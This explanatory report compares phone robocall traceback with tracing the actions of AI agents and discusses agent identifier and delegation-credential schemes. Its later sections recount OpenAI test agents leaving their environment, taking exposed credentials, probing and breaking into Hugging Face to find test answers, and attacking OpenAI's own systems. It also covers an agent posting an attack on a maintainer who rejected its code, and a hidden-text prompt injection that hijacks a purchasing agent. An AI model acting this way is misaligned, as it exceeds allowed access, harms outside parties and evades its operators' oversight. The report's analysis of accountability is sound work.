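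YouMail's totals provide a rough check on the car-warranty case. The operation was making about 1.7 billion calls a month at its 2021 rate, so an 80% fall would have removed about 1.3 billion a month. The national average fell from 144 million robocalls a day in June 2022 to 123 million in July, or by about 650 million over the month, but returned to 144 million in August. Some of the July drop may have been seasonal, since volume also fell by 11% in July 2023.

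The operation may have shrunk before the orders, or other callers may have quickly taken its place. The FCC may also have counted calls that never reached a phone. YouMail's *Robocalls Top 50.3 Billion in 2022, Matching 2021 Call Volumes* (2023) reports that the total for 2022 was almost the same as for 2021, "despite widespread enforcement efforts". In May 2023 the monthly total passed 5 billion for the first time since 2019. The orders seem to have stopped most of one campaign without reducing robocalls overall for long.

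### What happened to campaigns after enforcement

Prasad's dissertation tests the effect of enforcement on a wider set of campaigns. In Project Point of No Entry, the FTC took 31 actions against gateway providers, using 1,353 traced calls as evidence. Prasad compared recordings of those calls with recordings from the test lines. Matching campaigns accounted for 5.5% of the calls that the software had grouped into campaigns. In 2024, after the last of the traced calls, their share was 0.5% at the university's lines and 1.4% at the commercial honeypot. Prasad concludes that enforcement "ended virtually all relevant campaign activity".

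That conclusion is too strong without a comparison group. Robocall campaigns come and go, so many that the FTC never targeted may also have disappeared by 2024. The method also groups calls into one campaign only if their recordings are nearly identical. If the fraud ring that called the teacher recorded a new script, its old campaign would appear to have ended even though the ring was still calling.

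Some callers were clearly prepared to lose a carrier. The targeted campaigns used an average of 1.62 carriers each to get their calls into the network. One, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, used ten.

Enforcement was also slow. Of the 101 targeted campaigns that Prasad found on the university's lines, 96 had appeared there an average of 387 days before the first traced call in the FTC's evidence. Faster tracing wouldn't remove most of that delay, because most of it comes before the trace begins. Regulators could save more time by using honeypots to choose which calls to trace.

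### Fewer traces end abroad

The foreign share of traces fell from about 50% in 2020 to under 10% in 2025. This could mean that the gateway rules and carrier removals deterred fraudsters abroad, but a falling share can have several causes. Suppose the ITG had traced 100 calls in 2020, and half of them had ended abroad. Any of these changes would reduce the foreign share to about 10%:

- Foreign traces fall from 50 to about 6, and domestic traces stay at 50.
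- Foreign traces stay at 50, and domestic traces rise to 450.
- Forty of the foreign carriers register as American companies, and nothing else changes (if each accounts for one trace).

Only the first would be good evidence of deterrence. The second could happen because the ITG chose to trace more domestic calls. The third is relabelling, which is possible because carriers state their own country.

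The ITG's special effort to trace SIM boxes can explain only a little of the change. Those traces made up about 16% of the total in 2024. If the proportion was the same in 2025 and all of them ended in the US, leaving them out would raise the foreign share only from 10% to about 12%.

Relabelling could explain much more, but nobody has published an estimate of how common it is. The ITG could produce one by taking a random sample of self-declared American carriers and checking their owners, bank accounts and network addresses. Until someone does this, the fall shows only that fewer traces end at a company that declares itself foreign.

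Some of the illegal calls probably moved to SIM boxes. Placing calls this way costs more than sending them through a foreign internet carrier, and the ITG suggested in 2024 that fraudsters may have accepted the expense because their other calls were no longer getting through. If so, the rules made fraud more expensive even where they didn't stop it.

### Other ways to reach a victim

It is unclear whether SIM-box fraud is still growing. Rupy cites a decline that the ITG observed after it formed a task force with the large mobile carriers. TNS (2026) lists SIM boxes among the methods making scams more convincing and easier to scale, along with AI-cloned voices and attacks that combine several channels. The ITG has a reason to report success and TNS sells protection against such calls, so neither is a neutral source.

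The use of hacked office phone systems is even harder to measure. A fall in illegal calls from suspicious carriers could simply mean that more of these calls now come through the hacked systems of reputable carriers' customers.

The evidence of a move to live calls is mixed. Among FTC complaints that specified the type of call, the share about live callers rose from 24% in 2021 to 41% in 2024, then fell to 33% in 2025. But there were fewer live-call complaints in 2024 than in 2021, so the share rose only because robocall complaints fell faster. These complaints mostly concern telemarketing, and a small number of carefully targeted bank scams would barely change the totals.

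The attorneys general's count of 29.6 billion combines scam calls and texts, so it can't show whether scams have shifted from calls to texts. Regulators evidently see texts as a growing route for fraud. Since September 2024, the FCC has required mobile carriers to block texts that appear to come from numbers that should never send texts.

### Did traceback reduce harm?

The case for traceback depends on five claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

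1. **Illegal calls fell.** Complaints and calls to test numbers both dropped substantially between 2021 and 2024, so untargeted mass calling probably did decline. The main objection is that YouMail's total stayed flat. Both could be true if lawful reminders replaced illegal calls, but YouMail's figures can't confirm this, because its scam share for 2018 to 2021 leaves out the telemarketing calls that its 2026 figures include. Complaints also rose again in 2025.

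2. **Traces lead carriers to act against callers.** This is the best-supported claim, since most completed traces end with a warning or disconnection. However, a warning may change nothing, and the figures cover only completed traces.

3. **Callers who lose their service stop calling.** The car-warranty orders show that carriers can stop most of a large campaign within a day if all of them act together. An ordinary trace usually closes only one of a caller's accounts.

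4. **Traceback caused the decline.** Signing, call blocking, warning labels and lawsuits all expanded over the same years, and nobody has separated their effects. The FTC attributes the long fall in complaints to its own enforcement, including cases against internet phone companies, according to The Independent. Outside events matter too. The steepest fall in YouMail's series was 41% between February and April 2020, during the first pandemic lockdowns and before the FCC had chosen the ITG.

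5. **Fewer calls meant less harm.** Every unwanted call wastes some time, so a decline has value even if nobody was going to lose money. But reported fraud losses rose while complaints fell. Losses might have risen even more without traceback, but the national figures can't show that.

Tracing helps regulators find the carriers behind a campaign, and coordinated blocking can then stop most of its calls quickly. The system as a whole probably made cheap mass calling harder and pushed some fraudsters towards more expensive methods. There is no good evidence that traceback reduced the total amount of money people lose, and no way to tell how much of the decline in calls it caused.

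A fairly simple experiment could answer part of the question. The ITG can't trace every suspicious campaign, so it could choose at random which of the equally urgent ones to trace. Researchers could use honeypots to compare the traced campaigns with the others over the following months. They would count a new recording as part of the same campaign if it used the same callback number or carriers. This would show whether tracing stops callers or only makes them change carriers.

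## How an AI agent's actions differ from a phone call

Tracing the fake bank's call to the teacher depended on five conditions. The call took a single path to her phone. Every carrier on that path kept a record of the call and had a contract with the carrier that sent it. The FCC could remove a carrier from its register for refusing to answer traceback requests. The teacher knew when her phone rang. Finally, a person had arranged the call for a reason, usually money.

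Whether these conditions hold for an AI agent depends mostly on where its model runs and whether it passes work to other agents. Many agents use a hosted model, which runs on a vendor's servers. Others are self-hosted, meaning the model runs on machines the operator controls. Either kind may pass part of a task to other companies' agents.

| Condition | Agent using a hosted model | Self-hosted agent | Agent that delegates |
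|---|---|---|---|
| One path | Often, but the vendor is not on it | Often | No, work splits and rejoins |
| Record and contract at every hop | At the vendor and paid tools, but not at free web services | Only outside the operator's own systems | Depends on each company involved |
| Register | None, though the vendor can close an account | None, and nobody can recall a downloaded model | Only within a platform that has one |
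| Victim knows the time | If the harm is immediate | If the harm is immediate | Less often, since an error may pass through several agents first |
| Human with a purpose | Not always | Not always | Not always, and the harm may come from a combination of agents |

### Paths that split and rejoin

A phone call passes from one carrier to the next, and each carrier's records show which carrier the call came from. A model vendor isn't part of the equivalent chain for an AI agent's actions. In the raspberry order, the bakery's own software contacted the ordering service, so a trace from the wholesaler would end at the bakery without reaching the vendor.

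This gives investigators two possible routes to the operator of a hosted agent. They can follow the accounts and network addresses the agent used, or find the right session in the vendor's logs. A phone trace has only one route, so a hosted agent may be easier to trace in this respect.

An agent can use more than one vendor. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone attacker who broke into several Mexican government bodies using both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each vendor would have had only part of the record of the attack.

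Delegation complicates the path further, though splitting work among several agents does little harm to tracing. Suppose the bakery's agent asks one outside agent to find the cheapest wholesaler, another to check how the fruit is packed, and a third to arrange delivery. If the delivery agent sends a lorry to the wrong town, its records should lead back to the bakery's agent, much as one phone carrier's records lead to the next carrier.

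Tracing is harder when the results are combined. An order may depend on all three answers, and each may look reasonable on its own. Suppose each answer passed through three different companies, nine in all, and each company has a 90% chance of giving investigators a usable reply. The chance of tracing a particular answer to its source is 0.9³, or about 73%. The chance of tracing all three is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, while the chance of tracing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.9³)³, or about 98%.

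Investigators would therefore almost always find someone who was involved, but usually not everyone. That could be unfair, because the company they find may simply be the one that kept the best records.

Even a complete trace might not find a culprit, because each agent may have done roughly what its operator wanted. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

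### Missing records and borrowed accounts

Carriers keep call records partly because they bill each other. Model vendors and providers of paid tools have a similar reason to keep records and identify their customers. But agents also use web services that require no account. OpenAI (2026) said in its statement on the Hugging Face intrusion that its models had used public services for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots. Such services might be able to supply a network address, but they have no customer account to link it to.

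If an agent is self-hosted, its operator controls the record of what went into and out of the model, and can delete it or never create it. While Hugging Face was investigating a security incident, commercial models' safety filters blocked much of its forensic work, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as a benefit that none of the attacker's data left the company's systems. A criminal who self-hosts an agent can keep its data private in the same way.

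Open-weight models leave a smaller gap in tracing than it may seem, because many can be used without self-hosting. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI run them for customers and can link each use to an account. A fully self-hosted agent still needs an internet connection, and often a rented server, so it leaves some of the same evidence as a human hacker, but the vendor-based method that Chocron and colleagues propose can't trace it.

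Stolen credentials make any kind of agent harder to trace. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 10 July one of the company's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, then posted them where agents working on other tests could use them. Tracing the activity by account name would have led to people whose only mistake was leaving a password or key exposed.

A hacked office phone system misleads investigators much as a copied credential does, but it carries the fraudster's calls, so its login records may show where the intruder came from. The owner of a copied credential usually has no such evidence, because the agent uses the credential to contact the service directly. Several agents can share one credential, and one agent can use several, so an account name doesn't show how many agents were involved.

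### Nobody to strike off

No register like the Robocall Mitigation Database covers model vendors or agents. A vendor can close a customer's account, as an originating provider can, and it can also withdraw a model. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped running the internal research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face activity. But if a vendor ignored complaints, websites would have no duty to refuse traffic from its customers' agents.

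Withdrawing a model works only while the vendor controls it. Once an operator has downloaded an open-weight model, its publisher can't take the copy back.

Reid and colleagues distinguish settings by how much governance the agents in them share. One company may control all the agents, several companies may agree to shared rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. Removing an agent is most practical under shared rules. The bakery's ordering service could require every purchasing agent to register, and could expel any whose operator refused to answer questions. An expelled agent could still visit other shops, though, so it would lose much less than a carrier does when the whole American phone network refuses its calls.

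### Phone networks have gaps too

Supporters of agent tracing can reply that the phone system has always had gaps too. SIM boxes, hacked office systems and foreign carriers let in calls whose source is hard to find, yet traceback is still useful. The Blue-Grace traces never reached the caller, but they exposed a route that other scammers were using.

This is a good reason to think that tracing can be worthwhile without covering every agent, but it does not show that the gaps in phone tracing and agent tracing are alike. A call from a SIM box still enters through a mobile carrier that issued the SIM card and must answer trace requests. The nearest equivalent for a self-hosted agent is its internet provider or server company. That company may know its customer, but it usually sees encrypted traffic and has no reason to record each of the agent's actions.

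Calling Americans through a SIM box generally requires equipment and a helper inside the US, but a self-hosted agent can reach an American website from any country. The agent needs suitable hardware, but one downloaded model can run any number of agents.

Many dangerous operators currently use vendors' services instead of hosting models themselves. Chocron and colleagues note that these services are convenient and offer the strongest models, which attracts criminals too. For example, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. But effective tracing would encourage such groups to self-host, just as stricter rules on internet carriers may have pushed some phone fraudsters towards SIM boxes. Tracing through vendors will probably work best on operators who aren't trying to hide.

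### Harm that appears later

The teacher can give the minute her phone rang, which lets her carrier find one call among millions. The time is just as important for searching a vendor's logs. Suppose a vendor handles 10,000 new sessions a minute. It would have to search 10,000 sessions if the victim knows the minute, but about 100 million if the victim knows only the week.

Many victims of agents won't know the minute at which the agent acted. The wholesaler in the raspberry case learned of the mistake when the bakery refused to pay, days after the order. An agent might also change a price list or a customer record that nobody checks for months. By then the vendor may have deleted its logs.

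Something like this happened at Hugging Face before the main intrusion. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts. The agents had used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents had been testing for ways in, but found no sign that they had succeeded.

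OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the 13 May event. That report describes an agent using an exposed credential to look for a file, but the researchers said the probing appeared to go further. Either way, nearly four months passed before an outsider identified the event. A victim has little reason to start a trace when an attempt does no visible damage.

### Harm that nobody intended

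A phone scammer's goals help investigators. The scammer behind the fake bank may need a working callback number, which the ITG can trace, and needs a way to receive the teacher's money. The scammer also hopes to repeat the trick, so the calls tend to form a pattern.

An agent can cause harm that its operator did not seek, which Chocron and colleagues call unintentional, however serious it is. They give the example of an agent whose job is to stop customers from cancelling. It discovers that messages that make people feel guilty are effective, and escalates until it is harassing them. Another agent checks prices so often that it overwhelms the website it is monitoring. The price checker's operator gains nothing from the damage and leaves no payment to trace.

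Unintended harm can be easier to trace in one way, because the operator has no reason to disguise the agent or destroy records. It can also be harder, because the operator may not know that anything has happened. A scammer knows who called the teacher, even if he would never admit it, while the owner of the price checker might honestly deny causing the trouble.

Experts disagreed over whether the agent in the Hugging Face intrusion had "gone rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward, who said it had not, because it did what it was asked to do, although it cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Neither suggested that the agent had malicious goals of its own.

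The agent was looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Carreira noticed the agent used a setting that only simulates the result whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems.

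Motive would have been a misleading clue in this case. An investigator looking for someone who stood to gain from attacking Hugging Face might have suspected criminals or a foreign government. A company testing its own models would probably have seemed a less likely suspect.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI joined their evidence

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. For several days afterwards, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but didn't know whose agents were responsible.

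When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack. It didn't know which model the agent used, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Hugging Face's later replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, puts the total at 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July.

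Much of this evidence came from the middle of the path, where the agent had used a sandbox, an isolated space for running code, as a base for its attack. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left the sandbox open to the internet. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it retrieved some of the agent's logs from there while trying to stop the intrusion. In phone terms, the victim obtained an intermediate provider's records without having to ask for them, which few victims could count on doing.

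The size of the record also made it harder to use. Most of the agent's actions failed, and Hugging Face said, in a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that these failures hid the successful path. The company used AI to reconstruct what had happened. The reconstruction could explain in great detail how the attack worked, but finding out who was running the agent was a different problem.

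OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. It knew which models it was testing and had records of their activity, but it hadn't noticed that they had attacked another company. On 27 June a monitoring tool had warned staff about unusual network activity. They linked it to a cybersecurity test and decided they didn't need to stop the test. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

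The dates below combine the two companies' accounts with Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026).

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Suffers the intrusion and contains it | Does not notice the intrusion |
| 16 July | Announces the attack, with the model still unknown | – |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
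| 19 July | – | Investigates an alert about its own systems and sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company |
| 21 July | – | Announces that its models were responsible |

Sources told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. OpenAI's own report describes an earlier contact on 17 July, when the company asked Hugging Face about the attack. This makes the delay more striking, because OpenAI did not find out that its own agents might have been responsible until three days later.

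On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through three matching details. OpenAI's staff found stolen credentials in files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account at an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. It then told OpenAI that its own investigators had also found that outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

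The stolen credentials had pointed to the wrong people, but they also helped to solve the case. Both companies could recognise the distinctive text of each one, and the same credentials were very unlikely to turn up in two unrelated incidents.

The investigation benefited from a good deal of luck. The alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says that activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Without that alert, the investigation might have taken much longer. In a separate incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, two sources told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' role only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, had found it.

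It should also have been an easier case than most. OpenAI was both the model vendor and the operator, and it ran the agents on its own systems, so it had nearly all the evidence about where the attack began. If a customer had been running the agents elsewhere, OpenAI would have seen only the text going to and from its model, and the customer would have had to search for the rest.

Chocron and colleagues argue that ordinary investigations can solve individual cases like this one, but are too slow and laborious for large numbers of them. The Hugging Face case supports both points. The companies found the answer within a week after the attack ended, but they needed two security teams and a lucky alert to do it.

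### What a 24-hour duty would have changed

The FCC requires carriers to answer trace requests within 24 hours. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. If the law had set the same deadline for AI companies and Hugging Face had sent a request on Monday 13 July, the answer would have been due on Tuesday, six days before the companies made the connection.

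Hugging Face would first have had to know whom to ask. The teacher's phone company can see which carrier handed it the call, but Hugging Face didn't know which vendor's model was involved, or whether there was a vendor at all. It could have sent the same request to every large vendor, or started with OpenAI if its staff had already spotted the name of OpenAI's server in the logs.

The other option was to follow the path as the ITG does. Hugging Face would have asked Modal, Modal would have asked its customer, and the customer would have looked for the network address that had connected to its sandbox. With 24 hours for each reply, including OpenAI's, that could have taken until Thursday 16 July. It would have worked only if the customer had logged the connection and the address led to OpenAI. The duty would also have had to cover cloud companies and their customers, and there are far more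 of them than phone carriers.

A deadline doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The agents were running in OpenAI's own research systems, so OpenAI might have searched its customers' sessions, found nothing and said so in good faith. But the agents had posted some of the stolen credentials on an internal service in those research systems. If Hugging Face had supplied a way to recognise those credentials, and OpenAI had searched its research systems as well as its customer logs, it could have found a match.

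An answer by 14 July would have let OpenAI stop the tests several days earlier. Its agents were still breaking into parts of the company's own network on 19 July. OpenAI could also have warned the owners of other accounts that the agents had used. Hugging Face, which had reported the attack to law enforcement, would have known much sooner that it was not dealing with a criminal gang.

The duty would not have prevented the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the agents went from a first foothold to control of several Hugging Face computer clusters in under 13 hours, so a company could meet a 24-hour deadline and still answer too late. Much of the attack also took place over a weekend, when the FCC's clock for carriers doesn't run. Under that rule, the answer to a request sent on Saturday 11 July would not have been due before the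 end of Monday, and the attack was over by then.

An American rule also would not have bound every possible source. Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face might then have had no more success than the ITG had with GUGUcompany. The Blue-Grace traces ended when that company did not respond.

The best chance to prevent the July attack probably came in May. Wiedermann-Moeller said that OpenAI could have prevented it by catching the probing that month. A duty to answer requests would not have helped then, because nobody had sent one. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, has called for AI developers to release more information when their agents affect other companies' systems. A duty to notify those companies could have led OpenAI to warn Hugging Face in May, if OpenAI had recognised what its agents were doing. In the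 RubyGems case it apparently had not, so a request from outside would have been more useful.

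## Identifiers for AI agents and what they should vouch for

Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI on the first day of the attack if a reliable label in the traffic had identified the company behind the agents. Such a label, called an agent identifier, ties an action to a particular agent, deployment or operator, ideally in a way that others can verify. An early proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggested that unique identifiers could link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Those can all be different parties, so an identifier that leads to one may not help find the others.

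### What an identifier can name

In the bakery's raspberry order, an identifier could name at least six things.

| What it names | In the raspberry order | Use to the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor's model and its version | Little, since many other customers use the same one |
| Software | The agent runtime and its version | Little, unless that version has a known fault |
| Running instance | The session that placed this order | Leads to the right log at the bakery or the vendor |
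| Deployment | The bakery's purchasing agent, across all its orders | Shows whether the agent has caused trouble before |
| Operator | The bakery | Gives the wholesaler somebody to bill, sue or ask to stop |
| Person who delegated the task | The bakery's owner | Shows whether somebody with authority wanted the order |

The wholesaler most needs to know who the operator is, because it can bill the bakery without knowing which model the agent used. Next, it needs to know which instance placed the order, because the bakery may use its agent hundreds of times a month and only one session contains the order for twelve units. The identity of the person who delegated the task would matter more if the bakery claimed that an employee had placed the order without permission.

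The model's name narrows down the possible agents without singling one out, so *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) would call it a partial identifier. Common credentials have a similar limit. The OAuth standard, for example, lets people give one online service access to their account at another without sharing a password. It identifies the approved software but, as Sharif (2026) points out in *Agent Identity Framework*, not the particular agent running inside it.

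### IDs for each running instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session, its own ID. The ID has one part for the system and another for the session. It can also contain or link to other information, such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it.

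One example from Chan and colleagues involves phone fraud. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different vendors. Each sub-agent gives its ID to a phone company, which stores it with the call detail record. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues accept that the police might identify the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time. The scammer could also choose a vendor that doesn't issue IDs, unless the phone company required them.

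An ID is useful only if others can check it. Someone could alter it in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can prevent much of this. But the recipient must also trust whoever created the ID, a problem the paper sets aside. Misplaced trust in the signer was also the main weakness of call signing.

These IDs remain a research proposal. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and would still let agents without IDs use online services.

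### Credentials that show who delegated the task

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, start from the person who gives the agent its task. Their method extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons. The bakery's owner logs in with an identity provider, a company that confirms who its users are to other services, and registers the purchasing agent there. The owner then signs a delegation token *D*:

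*D* = Sign(*sk*, [*H*(*U*), *H*(*A*), limits, expiry])

*sk* is the owner's private key, *U* is a token that identifies the owner, and *A* is a token that identifies the agent. *H* turns each token into a short fingerprint, so substituting a different person or agent would invalidate the signature. The ordering service checks the signature, confirms both tokens with the identity provider, and checks that the request is within the limits.

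Those limits might have prevented the raspberry dispute. If the owner had capped the order at twice the usual total, and the ordering service had checked the wholesaler's price against the cap before confirming, the order for 120 trays would have failed and nobody would have needed to trace it.

Writing good limits is difficult because people instruct agents in ordinary language, and software can't reliably enforce a phrase like "don't spend too much". South and colleagues suggest having an AI model translate the instruction into precise rules, which the person then reviews. If an agent asks for approval too often, though, people may start approving requests without reading them.

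Many agents act with the user's own credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that a service's logs then don't show whether the agent or the user acted. A delegation credential solves this by naming the person and the agent separately. It establishes who had permission to act, but finding out who caused an outcome involving several agents is still largely an open problem, according to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

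Adoption is furthest along inside companies, where one organisation controls both the agents and the systems they use. The payments company Block uses a combination of existing identity standards in production, according to *AI Identity* (2026). Microsoft and Okta have also developed identity products for agents, but South found that such products had limited ability to work together. The harder case is when the companies are separate, as the bakery and the ordering service are.

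### Signed requests, payment schemes and standards

Websites can also check an agent each time it sends a request. Under a method called Web Bot Auth, the company that runs the agent publishes a public key at a fixed web address. The company's software signs each request with the matching private key, and the website verifies the signature much as a phone company verifies a signed call. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the method in 2025. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare supports it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's service, but it doesn't identify the customer who gave the agent its task.

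Payment networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses similar signatures to help merchants recognise agents that Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a payment token to use in place of the customer's card number. These schemes come closest to the FCC's register of carriers, because a card network can refuse an agent and already has rules that bind banks and merchants. But they cover only payments on those networks. The ordering service bought the raspberries on a trade account, so neither scheme would have helped the wholesaler.

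Official standards are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, began an initiative on agent standards and asked for comments on how to identify and authorise agents. Sharif's framework is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which has not adopted it. The draft expires in February 2027 unless someone updates it. It defines terms and layers but no message format that two companies could use. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safety controls depend on.

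### Who may issue an identifier

Carriers need a permit to sign calls, even if the checks behind it are weak, but there is often no such permit for agents. Sharif would allow a company to issue identifiers for its own agents, or to use a commercial service or public body. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* prefers decentralised identifiers, which anyone can generate without a central provider. They are unique and hard to forge, but they prove only that somebody holds a particular key.

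The Model Context Protocol, the common way of linking agents to tools, has relied on a method that lets any software register with a tool and receive credentials automatically. South calls this a critical flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable person or company. One remedy, which *AI Identity* attributes to an industry group, is a registry that records an owner for every identity. Some carriers have given false names in the Robocall Mitigation Database, so a registry of agents would also need someone to check its entries.

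### Claims that somebody can test

Sharif proposes five trust levels, from L0 for an unsigned agent to L4 for a fully audited one. A single scale is easy to use, but it combines questions that should stay separate. An agent could have carefully audited software but an operator whom nobody has checked, and the wholesaler would care much more about the operator.

Separate claims would be more useful, provided that each had a clear test:

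- The issuer has checked the operator's legal name against an official record.
- Somebody at the operator's contact address answered a test message in the past 30 days.
- A named person authorised the task, within stated limits.
- The issuer can suspend the agent itself.

An issuer could still lie about any of these, but a regulator could catch the lie without investigating the agent's behaviour. For instance, the regulator could test the second claim just by sending a message.

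No issuer can vouch for all four claims. A model vendor can suspend an account and knows who pays for it. But if the bakery bought its agent from a software company that rents the model, the vendor may know only the software company. Phone carriers have the same problem with resellers. Chan and colleagues mention such chains and leave most of the details for later work.

Delegation credentials handle this better, because the operator signs the authorisation and a separate identity provider confirms who the operator is. The strength of that confirmation can vary, because South and colleagues would allow a link to either an ordinary email account, which a fraudster can create in minutes, or a stronger form of digital identity. A service that receives the credential should be able to see which check the provider made.

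### Identifiers that get lost on the way

Calls lose their signatures when they cross older parts of the phone network, and agents' credentials can be lost in a similar way. Even if the bakery gives the ordering service a valid delegation credential, the wholesaler won't see it unless the ordering service passes it on.

South notes that the Model Context Protocol has no full standard for how a tool should identify itself to the next service on an agent's behalf. For older systems, the paper suggests a gateway that accepts a detailed agent credential and exchanges it for the simple key the old system expects. This lets companies keep their existing software, but it removes the details about the agent at a point where an investigator might need them. A gateway should therefore record which credential it exchanged for each request.

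Identifiers for agents would also achieve little until the services that agents contact can read and check them. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, no message signing and no protection against somebody resending an old message.

### Withdrawing an identifier

Agent credentials could be easier to cancel than carriers' permits. A delegation token can expire after a single task, which makes it useless to anyone who steals it later. The token can also list a web address where services check whether the owner has cancelled it. South recommends deleting a compromised agent's identity from every connected system, not just replacing its password or key. That works well inside one company, but a website with no connection to the company's systems won't receive the deletion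 notice.

Removing a dishonest operator is harder. A website can cancel an agent's key, but as Chan and colleagues point out, the agent can move to another service. With a common ID, several services could report the same agent to its vendor, which could shut it down. The vendor would have to be willing to act, and the operator could still open another account under a new name, as the owners of removed phone carriers do. Only a check on the people behind the account would make that harder.

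### The incentive to claim too much

Operators need a reason to use identifiers. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could limit how often agents without IDs may send requests, and let agents with IDs skip the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. But any such reward also gives people a reason to borrow an ID or get one from a careless issuer.

Website privacy seals are a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, probably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal. A high grade for agents could also attract untrustworthy operators, just as some of the worst carriers gave their calls the top attestation level.

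Services could judge each issuer on its record, as phone companies can judge signers. Chan and colleagues also suggest overseeing the organisations that certify agents and requiring them to disclose how they certify. Somebody would still have to penalise careless issuers, and the phone industry's own governing body has rarely penalised carriers.

### An agent with an account and no known operator

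In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent responded with a blog post attacking him. The agent had a stable name and an account on GitHub, which hosts the project's code, but nobody knew who was running it. Someone claiming to be the operator later came forward anonymously.

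The account connected the blog post to the rejected contribution and gave GitHub something to suspend. But it didn't identify anyone Shambaugh could contact about removing the post or hold responsible for it.

Several of the proposed identifiers would have had the same weakness. A decentralised identifier would have shown that the same key holder was behind every message, which the account already suggested. A signed web request would have led to a web address that the operator could have registered anonymously. A delegation credential would have helped only if GitHub had required one and the identity provider had checked more than an email address.

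Shambaugh most urgently needed a way to reach somebody who could stop the agent. An issuer could forward his complaint to the operator without making the operator's name public, and suspend the identifier if nobody replied within a day. This would work only on sites that require identifiers, since an agent with its own website could publish the same post without one.

### A hijacked agent with valid credentials

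Suppose a dishonest fruit seller hides text on its web page telling any visiting agent to buy from it at double the normal price. The bakery's agent reads the text and obeys. This attack is called prompt injection. The agent's credential is genuine and its signature is valid, and both correctly identify the bakery, which is the victim.

Sharif describes an agent's identity as "non-repudiable", meaning that nobody can later deny what was done with it. That is too strong for a hijacked agent. The signature proves that software with the right key sent the order, but the bakery should still be able to show that somebody else had manipulated the software. Sharif also proposes signing every action separately. This would produce a more detailed record but would not solve the problem, because the hijacked agent would sign each harmful action itself.

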